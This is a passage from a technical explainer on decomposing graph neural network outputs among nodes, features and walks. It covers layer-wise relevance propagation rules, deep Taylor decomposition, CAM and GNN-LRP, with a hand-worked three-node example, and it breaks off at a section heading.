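# Explaining graph neural network predictions by decomposing the output score onto nodes, features and paths

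## What does it mean to split a graph neural network's output among its inputs?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. GNNs can also sort the documents in a citation network by subject, or predict the sentiment of a sentence from its parse tree. Like most neural networks, a GNN outputs a number or a label without explaining it. Decomposition methods are one way to explain the output afterwards. They take the number that the network produced for a particular graph and divide it among the parts of the input, so that the shares add up to that number.

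Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, give two reasons for wanting such an explanation. A scientist may learn something new from a model that predicts well, and a user can check that the model uses the graph as intended rather than relying on an accidental pattern in its training data.

### Message passing

A node's features are the numbers attached to it. In a citation network, they may record which words a document contains. A separate table, the adjacency matrix, records the connections. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere.

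In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models followed a single scheme, which they named message passing. In each round, every node adds up messages computed from its neighbours' current features, and an update function turns that sum and the node's own features into new features. After a fixed number of rounds, a readout function turns the final features into a prediction. Gilmer and colleagues used the scheme to predict 13 properties of about 130,000 small molecules. The usual simulation takes around an hour to compute those properties for a molecule with nine heavy atoms.

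The simplest common version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Write H for the matrix that holds the features, one row per node. Each layer of a GCN does two things:

- Aggregate: Z = ΛH. The matrix Λ is the adjacency matrix with extra 1s on its diagonal, so that every node also counts as its own neighbour (a self-connection). The row of Z for a given node is therefore the sum of its own features and its neighbours' features.
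- Combine: H = ReLU(ZW). The matrix W holds weights that the network learned in training, the same ones for every node. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. The H on the left is the new feature matrix, which goes into the next layer.

Kipf and Welling also rescale Λ by dividing the entry for each pair of nodes by the square root of the product of their numbers of connections. This keeps the features from exploding or vanishing across many layers.

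What happens after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, the model predicts a class for each node from that node's row of H. One of Kipf and Welling's datasets, Cora, is a single graph of 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links, and the model has to assign each document to one of seven classes after training with labels for only 20 documents per class. In graph classification, the model makes one prediction for the whole graph, so the readout has to combine the rows. A typical choice, which Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) mention in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, is to sum over all nodes and then apply a softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities. The sum does not depend on the order in which the nodes are numbered.

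### A network small enough to do by hand

In a small example, three nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3. Each node has a single feature, with value 4 at node 1, −2 at node 2 and 1 at node 3. The network has two layers, all its weights equal 1, and Λ has no rescaling, so aggregation is plain addition. The first layer ends in a ReLU. The second has no ReLU, and its value at node 2 is the output. Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer network of this form, but with rescaling and a final softmax.

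| Node | Input feature | First-layer sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |

In the second layer, node 2 adds up the activations of all three nodes to get 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. If the task were to classify the whole graph, with a readout that sums over nodes, the output would also include the other two nodes' second-layer values, 5 and 3, for a total of 13.

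Node 3 complicates the split. Its first-layer activation is 0 because the −2 from node 2 outweighs its own 1, but its input still reaches the output through the first-layer sum at node 2.

### The graph enters at every layer

An image classifier receives its image at the first layer, and the connections between its neurons are the same for every image, whereas a GNN's connections change with the input. Schnake and colleagues stress that the graph enters the network again at each layer, where it determines which neurons connect to which. In the example, the features enter once and Λ enters twice.

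Suppose the edge between nodes 1 and 2 had an adjustable weight a instead of 1. As long as the first-layer sums at nodes 1 and 2 stay positive, the output would be 8a − 2a² − 1, which equals 5 at a = 1. The squared term appears because part of node 2's feature travels to node 1 in the first layer and back in the second, crossing the same edge twice. An expression like this gives no obvious single number for the edge's contribution.

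Dividing the output among the node features alone avoids the difficulty. But Schnake and colleagues argue that such a division may reflect only a node's importance in the first layer, and that it cannot show whether a node matters by itself or because of what it connects to. In one of their tests, a network had to distinguish two kinds of randomly grown graph in which every node had the same feature, the number 1. The network reached an accuracy above 95% using only the information in the connections.

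An unfolded diagram makes the repeated use of the graph easier to follow. It has a row of node copies for the input and one for each of the two layers, with a line from a copy in one row to a copy in the next wherever Λ has a nonzero entry. The result is an ordinary layered network whose connections follow the graph. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, draw it for a two-layer GCN on three nodes with self-connections, much like the one above. A prediction about a single node depends on only part of the diagram, which He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define as the node's computation graph. With L layers, this part includes no input from more than L steps away.

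A route through the diagram from the input to the output is a walk: a sequence of nodes, one per layer, in which each step either follows an edge or, thanks to a self-connection, stays where it is. With M nodes and L layers one can write down M^(L+1) sequences, which makes 27 in the example. Only nine of them end at node 2, and two of those would have to jump between nodes 1 and 3, where there is no edge. That leaves seven walks:

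- from node 1: 1→1→2 and 1→2→2
- from node 2: 2→1→2, 2→2→2 and 2→3→2
- from node 3: 3→2→2 and 3→3→2

The ReLU blocks the walks 2→3→2 and 3→3→2 because both pass through the first-layer copy of node 3. The other five walks carry everything that reaches the output. Real GNNs have many features per node, each with its own neuron, so a neuron-level walk also specifies which neuron it passes through in each node. With one feature per node, node-level and neuron-level walks are the same.

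### Output score, relevance and conservation

The output score is the number to be divided among the inputs. If the model predicts a quantity, such as an energy, the output score is that quantity. If the model is a classifier, the output score is usually the logit, which is the value for one class before the softmax. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study of biological networks, starts from the logit of the predicted class and works back through the classifier, the pooling over nodes and the graph layers. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, an earlier study of how individual people walk, also removes the softmax before dividing the score.

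The choice of which score to decompose matters. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a model that gives two classes scores of 5 and 3 produces the same probabilities as one that gives them 2 and 0. But decomposing the higher class score divides 5 among the inputs in the first model and only 2 in the second.

Relevance is the share of the output score that a method assigns to some part of the network or its input: a neuron, a feature, a node, an edge or a walk. It can be negative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, read a positive relevance as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Conservation is the requirement that the relevances add up to the output score:

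R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

where f(x) is the output score for the input x. LRP gets there by imposing the requirement locally. Each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received from above, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current that flows into a junction equals the current that flows out, and hence the current that enters the circuit equals the current that leaves it. Conservation also makes it legitimate to pool. The relevances of a node's features add up to the relevance of the node, just as one can sum the three colour values of a pixel.

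The first applications of LRP to GNNs assign none of the output score to the graph's structure. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that these methods treat the adjacency matrix as part of the model, because any share assigned to it would be missing from the nodes' total.

### Decomposition among other kinds of explanation

Yuan and colleagues sort the methods for explaining single predictions into four families: gradient or feature methods, perturbation methods, surrogate methods and decomposition methods. The example shows how differently these methods can score the same three inputs.

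Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A small increase in the feature of node 1 or node 2 raises the output by twice that increase, while the same increase for node 3 raises it by an equal amount. Sensitivity analysis, the simplest such method, squares these rates and gives scores of 4, 4 and 1. Nodes 1 and 2 therefore tie, although node 1 adds a large positive number to the sum and node 2 adds a negative one. The scores add up to 9, the squared length of the gradient, and have no particular relation to the 5. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) make the same point with a linear model, f(x) = Σ xᵢwᵢ, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The natural decomposition gives input i a score of xᵢwᵢ, while sensitivity analysis gives it wᵢ², whatever the value of xᵢ. Montavon and colleagues use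 the example of a picture of a car, where sensitivity analysis shows what would make it more or less a car and decomposition shows what makes it a car at all. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the same difference on a graph in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). They trained a GNN to predict how a disease spreads from sick nodes to their neighbours. When they used sensitivity analysis to explain why one node ended up infected, it put much of the weight on that node itself, because the node would have been more infected at the end if it had been sicker at the start.

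Perturbation methods alter the input and run the model again. The simplest, occlusion, removes one part at a time. Setting node 1's feature alone to 0 changes the output from 5 to 0. Setting node 2's alone to 0 changes it to 10, and setting node 3's alone to 0 changes it to 4. The resulting scores, 5, −5 and 1, have sensible signs but add up to 1 rather than the output of 5. GNNExplainer, an early and influential method designed for GNNs, learns a mask over the edges that preserves the model's prediction, and its mask values need not add up to the output either.

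Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour and explain the simpler model. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), which presents a benchmark of chemical data, raises an objection to two such methods, that their explanations are faithful to the surrogate and so may get worse where the surrogate cannot mimic the original. Decomposition works on the original network, so it needs access to the weights. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) class it as white-box for that reason in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. Someone who can only query a model cannot use it.

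The families overlap. CAM scores nodes by applying the classifier's weights to their final features. The survey by Yuan and colleagues lists it under gradient and feature methods, while the one by Kakkad and colleagues lists it under decomposition. *GraphSVX* (2021) fits a surrogate to perturbed inputs and then uses it to divide the prediction among nodes and features. He and Mishne prove that in a GNN without nonlinearities, removing an edge from a single layer changes the output by exactly the gradient for that edge in that layer. The label "decomposition" therefore describes what the scores are meant to be, which is shares of the actual output, better than it describes how a method computes them.

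### How should the 5 be divided?

Conservation narrows the choice very little. Giving each node 5/3 satisfies it. So does dividing the output in proportion to each feature's absolute value, which gives node 1 about 2.86, node 2 about 1.43 and node 3 about 0.71. Bach and colleagues use a scheme of this second type as a counterexample and conclude that a decomposition that conserves the total is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. In a linear model, the scheme gives every input a share with the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. In the example, it would give node 2 more than a quarter of the output, even though removing node 2's feature doubles the output.

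Node 2 should presumably get a negative share, which leaves nodes 1 and 3 to divide more than 5 between them. The size of the negative share is less clear. Node 2's value of −2 reaches the output along two open walks, 2→1→2 and 2→2→2, and lowers it by 2 each time, which suggests a share of −4. It also holds the first-layer activation of node 3 at 0, where it would otherwise be 1. Counting this suppressed activation as well gives −5, the occlusion score. The other shares would have to total 9 if node 2 gets −4, or 10 if it gets −5. It is not obvious which node should receive the extra 1, since it represents activation that never reached the output.

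## How is a score passed back to nodes and their features?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first assigns the whole output score to the output neuron as its relevance. It splits that relevance among the neurons that feed into the output neuron, then splits each of their shares among the neurons one layer below, and continues until all of it is assigned to the input features. The final scores therefore depend on the rule for splitting each neuron's relevance.

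### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Suppose neuron k has inputs aⱼ with weights wⱼₖ, and a bias bₖ, which is a learned constant that does not depend on the input. The neuron computes the sum zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ and outputs ReLU(zₖ). Input j contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum. The plain rule, LRP-0, gives it the same proportion of the neuron's relevance Rₖ:

share of input j = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

An input that feeds several neurons gets a share from each, and its relevance is the total of those shares.

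Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 1. Its sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so LRP-0 gives the inputs 3 and −2. These add up to 1, but each is larger than the amount being divided, because the contributions nearly cancel. If the second input were 2.9 and the relevance still 1, the shares would be 30 and −29. Several variants of the rule restrain this effect:

- The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.25, the shares are 2.4 and −1.6. All of a neuron's shares shrink by the same factor, negative ones included, and the missing relevance (0.2 here) goes to no input.
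- The gamma rule (LRP-γ), which Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the proportions. With γ = 1, the contributions become 6 and −2 and the shares 1.5 and −0.5.
- The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions, so the shares are 1 and 0. The gamma rule approaches it as γ grows, provided that no input is negative.
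- The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule.

Researchers have chosen among these rules largely by testing them. In their 2017 review, Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well on one image classifier, CaffeNet, but that the positive-only setting was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Users also apply different rules to different layers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, reports that the resulting maps match the model's behaviour better than those from any single rule. It also warns that some rules give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. The gamma rule can do this when an input reaches the output along two routes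 that cancel, because the rule enlarges only the positive route.

### What happens to the biases

A bias contributes to the sum but is not part of the input. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat it as an extra input with the constant value 1 and assign it a share of the relevance like any other input. Relevance assigned to a bias is not passed back any further, so the input scores no longer add up exactly to the output.

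Suppose the example neuron has a bias of −0.5, which lowers its output to 0.5, and that its relevance is also 0.5. LRP-0 still gives the inputs 3 and −2, for a total of 1, and assigns −0.5 to the bias. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives the inputs about 0.86 and −0.29, for a total of 0.57. The positive-only rule ignores the negative bias and the negative contribution, so the inputs receive 0.5 and 0, which restores conservation. A positive bias takes relevance away from the inputs under all these rules. Leaving it out of the denominator avoids this, but the inputs then also receive the part of the score that the bias produced.

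Rounding is a separate source of error. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that large relevances can accumulate in the lower layers of very deep models, where the limited precision of computer arithmetic can cause errors.

### The same rule in a graph layer

A graph convolution layer first adds up neighbours' features and then applies weights and a ReLU. Writing both steps as one gives, for feature k of node K,

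new feature = ReLU( Σ over J and j of Λ(K,J) · H(J,j) · W(j,k) )

where J runs over the nodes and j over their features. This is an ordinary neuron. Its inputs are all the features of all the nodes, and its weight on feature j of node J is Λ(K,J) · W(j,k). LRP-0 therefore becomes

R(J,j) = Σ over K and k of [ Λ(K,J) · H(J,j) · W(j,k) / z(K,k) ] · R(K,k)

where z(K,k) is the sum inside the ReLU. If no edge joins J and K, Λ(K,J) is 0 and no relevance passes between them. The relevance of a node is the sum over its features. The gamma version, which Schnake and colleagues derive, replaces W(j,k) with W(j,k) + γ · max(0, W(j,k)). They also keep the shares from different nodes K apart instead of adding them, which lets them score whole paths.

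In the three-node example, the output of 5 is the sum of the first-layer activations 2, 3 and 0. Those are therefore also the relevances of the three first-layer copies. Each copy divides its relevance among the input features that it added up:

| First-layer copy | Relevance | Share of node 1 | Share of node 2 | Share of node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | none |
| Node 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
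| Node 3 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | −4 | 1 |

The node scores are 8, −4 and 1. Node 2 gets −4 rather than its occlusion score of −5 because a neuron with an activation of 0 gets no relevance and so passes none down. The scores therefore leave out node 2's suppression of node 3's activation.

The gamma rule gives the same scores for every γ here, since all the weights equal 1 and the extra factor cancels. One of the features is negative, however, so a rule that kept only positive contributions would instead produce 4.4, 0 and 0.6. Boosting positive weights is equivalent to boosting positive contributions when the inputs to a layer are nonnegative, which is always true after a ReLU but not necessarily for the raw features of a graph.

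### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The scores 8, −4 and 1 also equal the features 4, −2 and 1 multiplied by the derivatives of the output with respect to them, 2, 2 and 1. The same holds for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. One can prove this by working down the network one layer at a time.

Let gₖ be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation aₖ, and suppose that Rₖ = aₖgₖ for every neuron in some layer. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1 and the relevance is the output itself. An active neuron has aₖ = zₖ, so it passes (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖgₖ = aⱼwⱼₖgₖ to input j. An inactive neuron passes down neither relevance nor gradient. Adding up the shares that input j receives gives aⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖgₖ over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is gⱼ, so Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. The same argument applies to each layer down to the input.

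The equality still holds when the network has biases, as long as they stay in the denominator, but conservation fails. In a network without biases, doubling all the features doubles the output. For any function that scales this way, the products of each input and its derivative add up to the function's value, which is why 8, −4 and 1 add up to 5.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) lists the conditions under which the rule is equivalent to gradient times input, because other papers had stated the equivalence too broadly. The rule must have no stabiliser, and the network may use no nonlinearities other than ReLU and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several inputs. This excludes networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM networks used for text. Where the conditions hold, gradient times input is the better way to compute the scores. As *A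 Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, it involves no division and so needs no stabiliser ε, whose value is rather arbitrary and matters most where the denominator is small.

Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 also has the gradient's faults. In deep networks the gradient can change erratically between similar inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier. By contrast, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the gamma rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule and also as a gradient biased towards positive values. For one two-layer GNN, Schnake and colleagues used γ = 2 in the first layer and γ = 1 in the second.

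The choice between "gradient" and "propagation" methods can matter less than their names suggest. In *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025) studied how climate and land use affect networks of plants and pollinators. They rejected relevance propagation as harder to interpret and kept several gradient methods, including a smoothed form of gradient times input. Without smoothing, gradient times input would have been equivalent to LRP-0 in the ReLU layers of their network.

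### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation alone does not determine the rule. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) uses the Taylor expansion as a principle for deriving specific rules.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point x̃ plus one term for each input:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

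with the derivatives taken at x̃. If f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum can serve as relevances. For a picture of a building, a good reference point would be the same picture with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so Montavon and colleagues expand each neuron separately.

An active ReLU neuron is a linear function, which makes its expansion exact. The example neuron computes x₁ − x₂ at the point (3, 2), and it has a zero wherever x₁ = x₂. Each rule corresponds to a different reference point, and an input's share is its distance from the reference value times its weight:

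| Rule | Reference point | Share of the input 3 | Share of the input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | (0.6, 0.4) | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive-only | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Squared weights | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron still outputs 0.2 at the epsilon rule's reference point, exactly the amount of relevance the rule loses. The last row shows a rule that Montavon and colleagues derive for inputs that can take any value. Its reference point is the point closest to the actual input where the neuron outputs zero, and it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Even the input with the negative weight gets a positive share, because its actual value of 2 makes the sum larger than the reference value of 2.5 would.

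The table also shows a weakness of LRP-0, which computes shares relative to a point where everything is zero. Samek and colleagues argue that such a distant reference brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. On a graph, every feature of every node is 0 at that point, which may not correspond to any real molecule or document.

The justification assumes that a neuron's relevance behaves like its activation times a constant, at least for small changes in the layer below. This holds exactly at the output. Further down, the "constant" depends on the activations, though only through nested sums over many neurons. Both Samek and colleagues and Schnake and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak enough to ignore, but their argument only makes this plausible and doesn't bound the error. Montavon and colleagues also require biases of zero or less, which guarantees that each neuron outputs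 zero when all its inputs are zero, and their derivation of the positive-only rule requires nonnegative inputs.

They also want every relevance to be nonnegative, which assumes that the input contains no evidence against the prediction. This is a strong assumption for many graphs. For example, a molecule can easily contain one group of atoms that makes it more soluble and another that makes it less soluble.

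Their main test of conservation used images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Expanding the whole network at a nearby zero lost a large part of the relevance, whereas expanding it neuron by neuron conserved the relevance. But they had kept the biases at or below zero throughout training, so the network met the theory's conditions by design.

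### Class activation mapping and excitation backpropagation

Other methods that spread a class score over an input came to graphs from image recognition. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted two of them, class activation mapping (CAM) and excitation backpropagation, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (CVPR 2019).

CAM applies to networks that average the final features over all nodes and then use a single linear classifier. The score for a class c is

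yᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ · (1/N) Σₙ Fₖₙ

where N is the number of nodes, Fₖₙ is final feature k of node n, and wₖᶜ is the classifier's weight on that feature. Each node supplies its own part of this sum, and CAM uses Σₖ wₖᶜFₖₙ as the node's score, with negative values set to 0. Apart from the clipping and the factor 1/N, this is LRP-0 stopped at the last graph layer.

Stopping at the final node features makes a large difference to the scores. In the three-node example with a sum readout and a classifier weight of 1, the output is 13, and CAM gives the nodes 5, 5 and 3. LRP-0 distributes the same 13 over the input features as 20, −10 and 3. Node 2 ties for the highest CAM score because its final feature includes the message from node 1. LRP traces that amount back to node 1 and gives node 2 a negative score for its own input feature.

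Kakkad and colleagues note that CAM's dependence on averaging also limits it to graph classification. A variant called Grad-CAM replaces the classifier's weights with the average derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, so it works with other classifiers and at earlier layers. It is equivalent to CAM at the last layer of the network that Pope and colleagues used.

Excitation backpropagation assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen class and passes it back layer by layer to the input, in proportion to each neuron's activation times the positive part of its weight. This is the positive-only rule with a different starting value. The scores cannot be negative. They show only relative importance because the procedure always starts from 1, whatever the model's class score. In the example with an output of 5, dropping the negative contribution of node 2 gives 0.88, 0 and 0.12,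 which are the positive-only scores divided by 5.

### Two studies from 2019

Pope and colleagues compared these methods with a simple gradient method on five classification tasks. Two used scene graphs, in which nodes are objects in a photograph and edges are relationships between them. The network classified scenes as country or urban in one task and as indoor or outdoor in the other. Each object had 2,048 features from a pretrained image model. In the other three tasks, the network predicted whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, whether it inhibits the enzyme β-secretase, and whether it activates the estrogen receptor. The datasets ranged from about 1,500 molecules to about 16,000 scene graphs. Each network had three graph convolution layers followed by averaging and a softmax classifier.

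They scored the explanations on fidelity, contrastivity and sparsity. Fidelity was the drop in accuracy after removing every node scoring above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Contrastivity was the percentage of highlighted nodes that were highlighted for only one of the two classes. Sparsity was the percentage of nodes highlighted for neither class. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five tasks.

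| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.77 | 0.2 to 14.2 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 0.11 to 0.36 | 99.99 to 100 | 2.6 to 9.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.06 to 0.38 | 29.7 to 68.4 | 30.1 to 64.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.04 to 0.35 | 73.4 to 97.2 | 31.3 to 76.3 |

The contrastive version in the last row is meant to identify what is specific to one class. Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and the contrastive version for large ones, where a user cannot inspect every node. They reject the gradient method for explaining particular classes, despite its high fidelity, because it highlights almost the same nodes for both classes.

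The fidelity figures are hard to compare. On the molecules, the gradient method highlighted more than 99% of the atoms, so the test removed nearly the whole molecule and a large loss of accuracy is expected. Excitation backpropagation left at least 30% of the atoms in place and still came close to the gradient's fidelity on two of the three molecular tasks. CAM's near-perfect contrastivity may also result partly from how the method is constructed. With two classes, a node that counts towards one class tends to count against the other, and clipping negative scores removes it from the second map. The comparison included no version of LRP with negative scores.

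*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, a 2019 workshop paper by Baldassarre and Azizpour, applies layer-wise relevance propagation, a decomposition method, alongside sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. They judged the results case by case instead of computing summary measures. They trained their disease network on 100,000 artificial graphs of up to 30 nodes, in which a sick node infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the edge between them is marked "virtual".

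The infection rule is known, so one can check each explanation against it. For a healthy node that became infected, LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and to the fact that the edge was not virtual, and negative relevance to the node's own initial health. For an immune node next to a sick one, LRP attributed most of the negative prediction to the immune node itself. Guided backpropagation attributed it to the sick neighbour, which is wrong because a sick neighbour does not explain why a node stays healthy.

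Baldassarre and Azizpour coded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 because, under LRP, a feature with the value 0 contributes nothing and gets no relevance. If "healthy" had been coded as 0, LRP could not have cited a node's health in an explanation. The explanations also depended on how the network combined messages. When a node had two sick neighbours, every explanation method found only one of them if the network used max pooling, but found both if it used sum pooling. However, the sum-pooling network wrongly predicted infection for an immune node surrounded by sick ones.

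Their second network predicted how well about 1,000 organic molecules dissolve in water. LRP gave positive relevance to oxygen–hydrogen groups and negative relevance to nonpolar rings and long hydrocarbon chains, which agrees with ordinary chemistry. Guided by the scores, they edited one molecule by hand, changing single carbon–oxygen bonds to double bonds and then removing oxygen atoms, and the predicted solubility fell. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, which they chose themselves. They report using the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, although the formula in their appendix keeps only positive contributions. That formula would give every share the same sign as the prediction, so their mixed signs presumably come from the ordinary epsilon rule.

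### What a node score leaves out

The disease network could assign relevance to edges because its edges had features. Most of the graphs discussed so far have edges without features, which get no relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest looking at the relevance after each round of message passing as well as at the input. In the three-node example, this would give the intermediate relevances 2, 3 and 0 alongside the node scores 8, −4 and 1. The intermediate relevances would show that nothing passed through node 3 in the first layer, but not how much of node 1's score of 8 went through node 2.

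Node scores also do not show whether a node matters by itself or through its connections. Node 2 would still get −4 if that whole amount had come from its feature staying at node 2, without passing through node 1. In a sentence, a word such as "not" may affect the predicted sentiment mainly by reversing the meaning of the word it modifies, which separate scores for the two words do not show.

Schnake and colleagues respond by scoring the routes themselves. Adding up the scores of all routes that start at a node gives that node's score, so the 8, −4 and 1 can still be recovered.

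## How can the score be assigned to paths through the graph?

GNN-LRP divides the output score among walks, the sequences of nodes along which information passes from the input to the output. Schnake and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 preprint and published it in a journal in 2022. Ordinary LRP treats the node features as the input and the graph as a fixed part of the network, and GNN-LRP reverses these roles.

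### The output as a polynomial in the edges

In the three-node example, let a be the weight of the edge between nodes 1 and 2, let b be the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the weights of the self-connections. All five equal 1. The first-layer sums are then 4s₁ − 2a at node 1, 4a − 2s₂ + b at node 2 and s₃ − 2b at node 3. Node 3's sum is negative, so its ReLU outputs 0. The second layer adds up the activations at node 2:

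f = a(4s₁ − 2a) + s₂(4a − 2s₂ + b) = 4as₁ − 2a² + 4as₂ − 2s₂² + bs₂

Setting every weight to 1 gives 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 + 1 = 5. Each term contains two weights because each layer multiplies by Λ once. In a network with T layers, each term would contain T weights.

The formula holds only near the actual graph. If b dropped below 0.5, node 3's first-layer sum would become positive and the output would gain the term b(s₃ − 2b). Schnake and colleagues therefore describe the output as *locally* polynomial.

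Multiplying each edge weight by the derivative of the output with respect to it, as gradient times input does for features, gives 4 for a, 4 for s₁, 1 for s₂, 1 for b and 0 for s₃. These scores add up to 10 rather than 5, because each term of the polynomial is counted once for each of its two weights. With T layers, the total would be T times the output. Schnake and colleagues also object that a first-order analysis cannot identify effects that depend on several edges jointly, which the products in the polynomial represent.

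### Why only one order of terms survives

A higher-order Taylor expansion can capture these products because it also includes second and higher derivatives, each multiplied by a product of changes in the inputs. Such an expansion normally has terms of many orders and requires choosing a sensible reference point. Proposition 1 of Schnake and colleagues removes both difficulties for a certain class of networks.

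The proposition requires the combine functions and the readout to be piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying their inputs by a positive number multiplies their outputs by the same number. Linear layers with ReLUs and no biases satisfy both conditions. The reference point is a copy of the graph with every weight multiplied by a small positive number s. As s approaches 0, all terms vanish except those of order T, which leaves

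f(Λ) = Σ over bags B of R(B)

R(B) = (1/α!) · (∂ᵀf / ∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T

A bag is an unordered collection of T edges in which the same edge can appear more than once. Its edges have weights λ₁ to λ_T, and α! is the product of the factorials of the number of times each distinct edge appears.

The proof starts from the fact that multiplying every weight in Λ by s multiplies the output by sᵀ. Halving all the weights in the example reduces the output from 5 to 1.25. Such scaling never changes the sign of a neuron's sum, so every ReLU stays open or stays closed as the weights shrink from their values in the actual graph towards zero, and the output along that line is a single polynomial of degree T. Its derivatives of order less than T still contain weights, so they shrink to 0 as the reference point approaches zero. Its derivatives of order greater than T are 0 everywhere, and those of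 order T are constants.

In the example, the second derivative of f with respect to a is −4. The bag that contains edge 1–2 twice has α! = 2, so its score is −4/2 = −2, which is the coefficient of a² in the polynomial. The scores of the other bags are the remaining coefficients.

If the network has biases, the second-order terms no longer add up to the output. For example, a small bias c at node 2 in the first layer would add cs₂ to the output, a term with one weight instead of two. The second-order terms would still add up to 5, but the output would be 5 + c.

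### From bags to walks

A bag doesn't record the order in which a message crosses its edges. To see what this hides, suppose that the example network classifies the whole graph and has an output of 13, the sum over all three nodes. Five of the bags then contain two walks with nonzero scores, for example:

- Edges 1–2 and 2–3 form a bag with a score of 5. It contains the walks 1→2→3, with a score of 4, and 3→2→1, with a score of 1.
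- Edge 1–2 and node 2's self-connection form a bag with a score of 2. It contains 1→2→2, with a score of 4, and 2→2→1, with a score of −2.

A walk-based explanation shows in which layer a message crossed an edge, and it separates positive and negative contributions that would cancel out in a bag.

Schnake and colleagues separate the walks by giving each layer its own copy of Λ. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the output is linear in each copy, so differentiating twice with respect to entries of the same copy gives 0. A nonzero term must therefore contain exactly one edge from each layer, and consecutive edges must meet at a node, so the edges form a walk. Proposition 2 shows that the scores of a bag's walks add up to the bag's score.

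### GNN-GI, the nested gradient version

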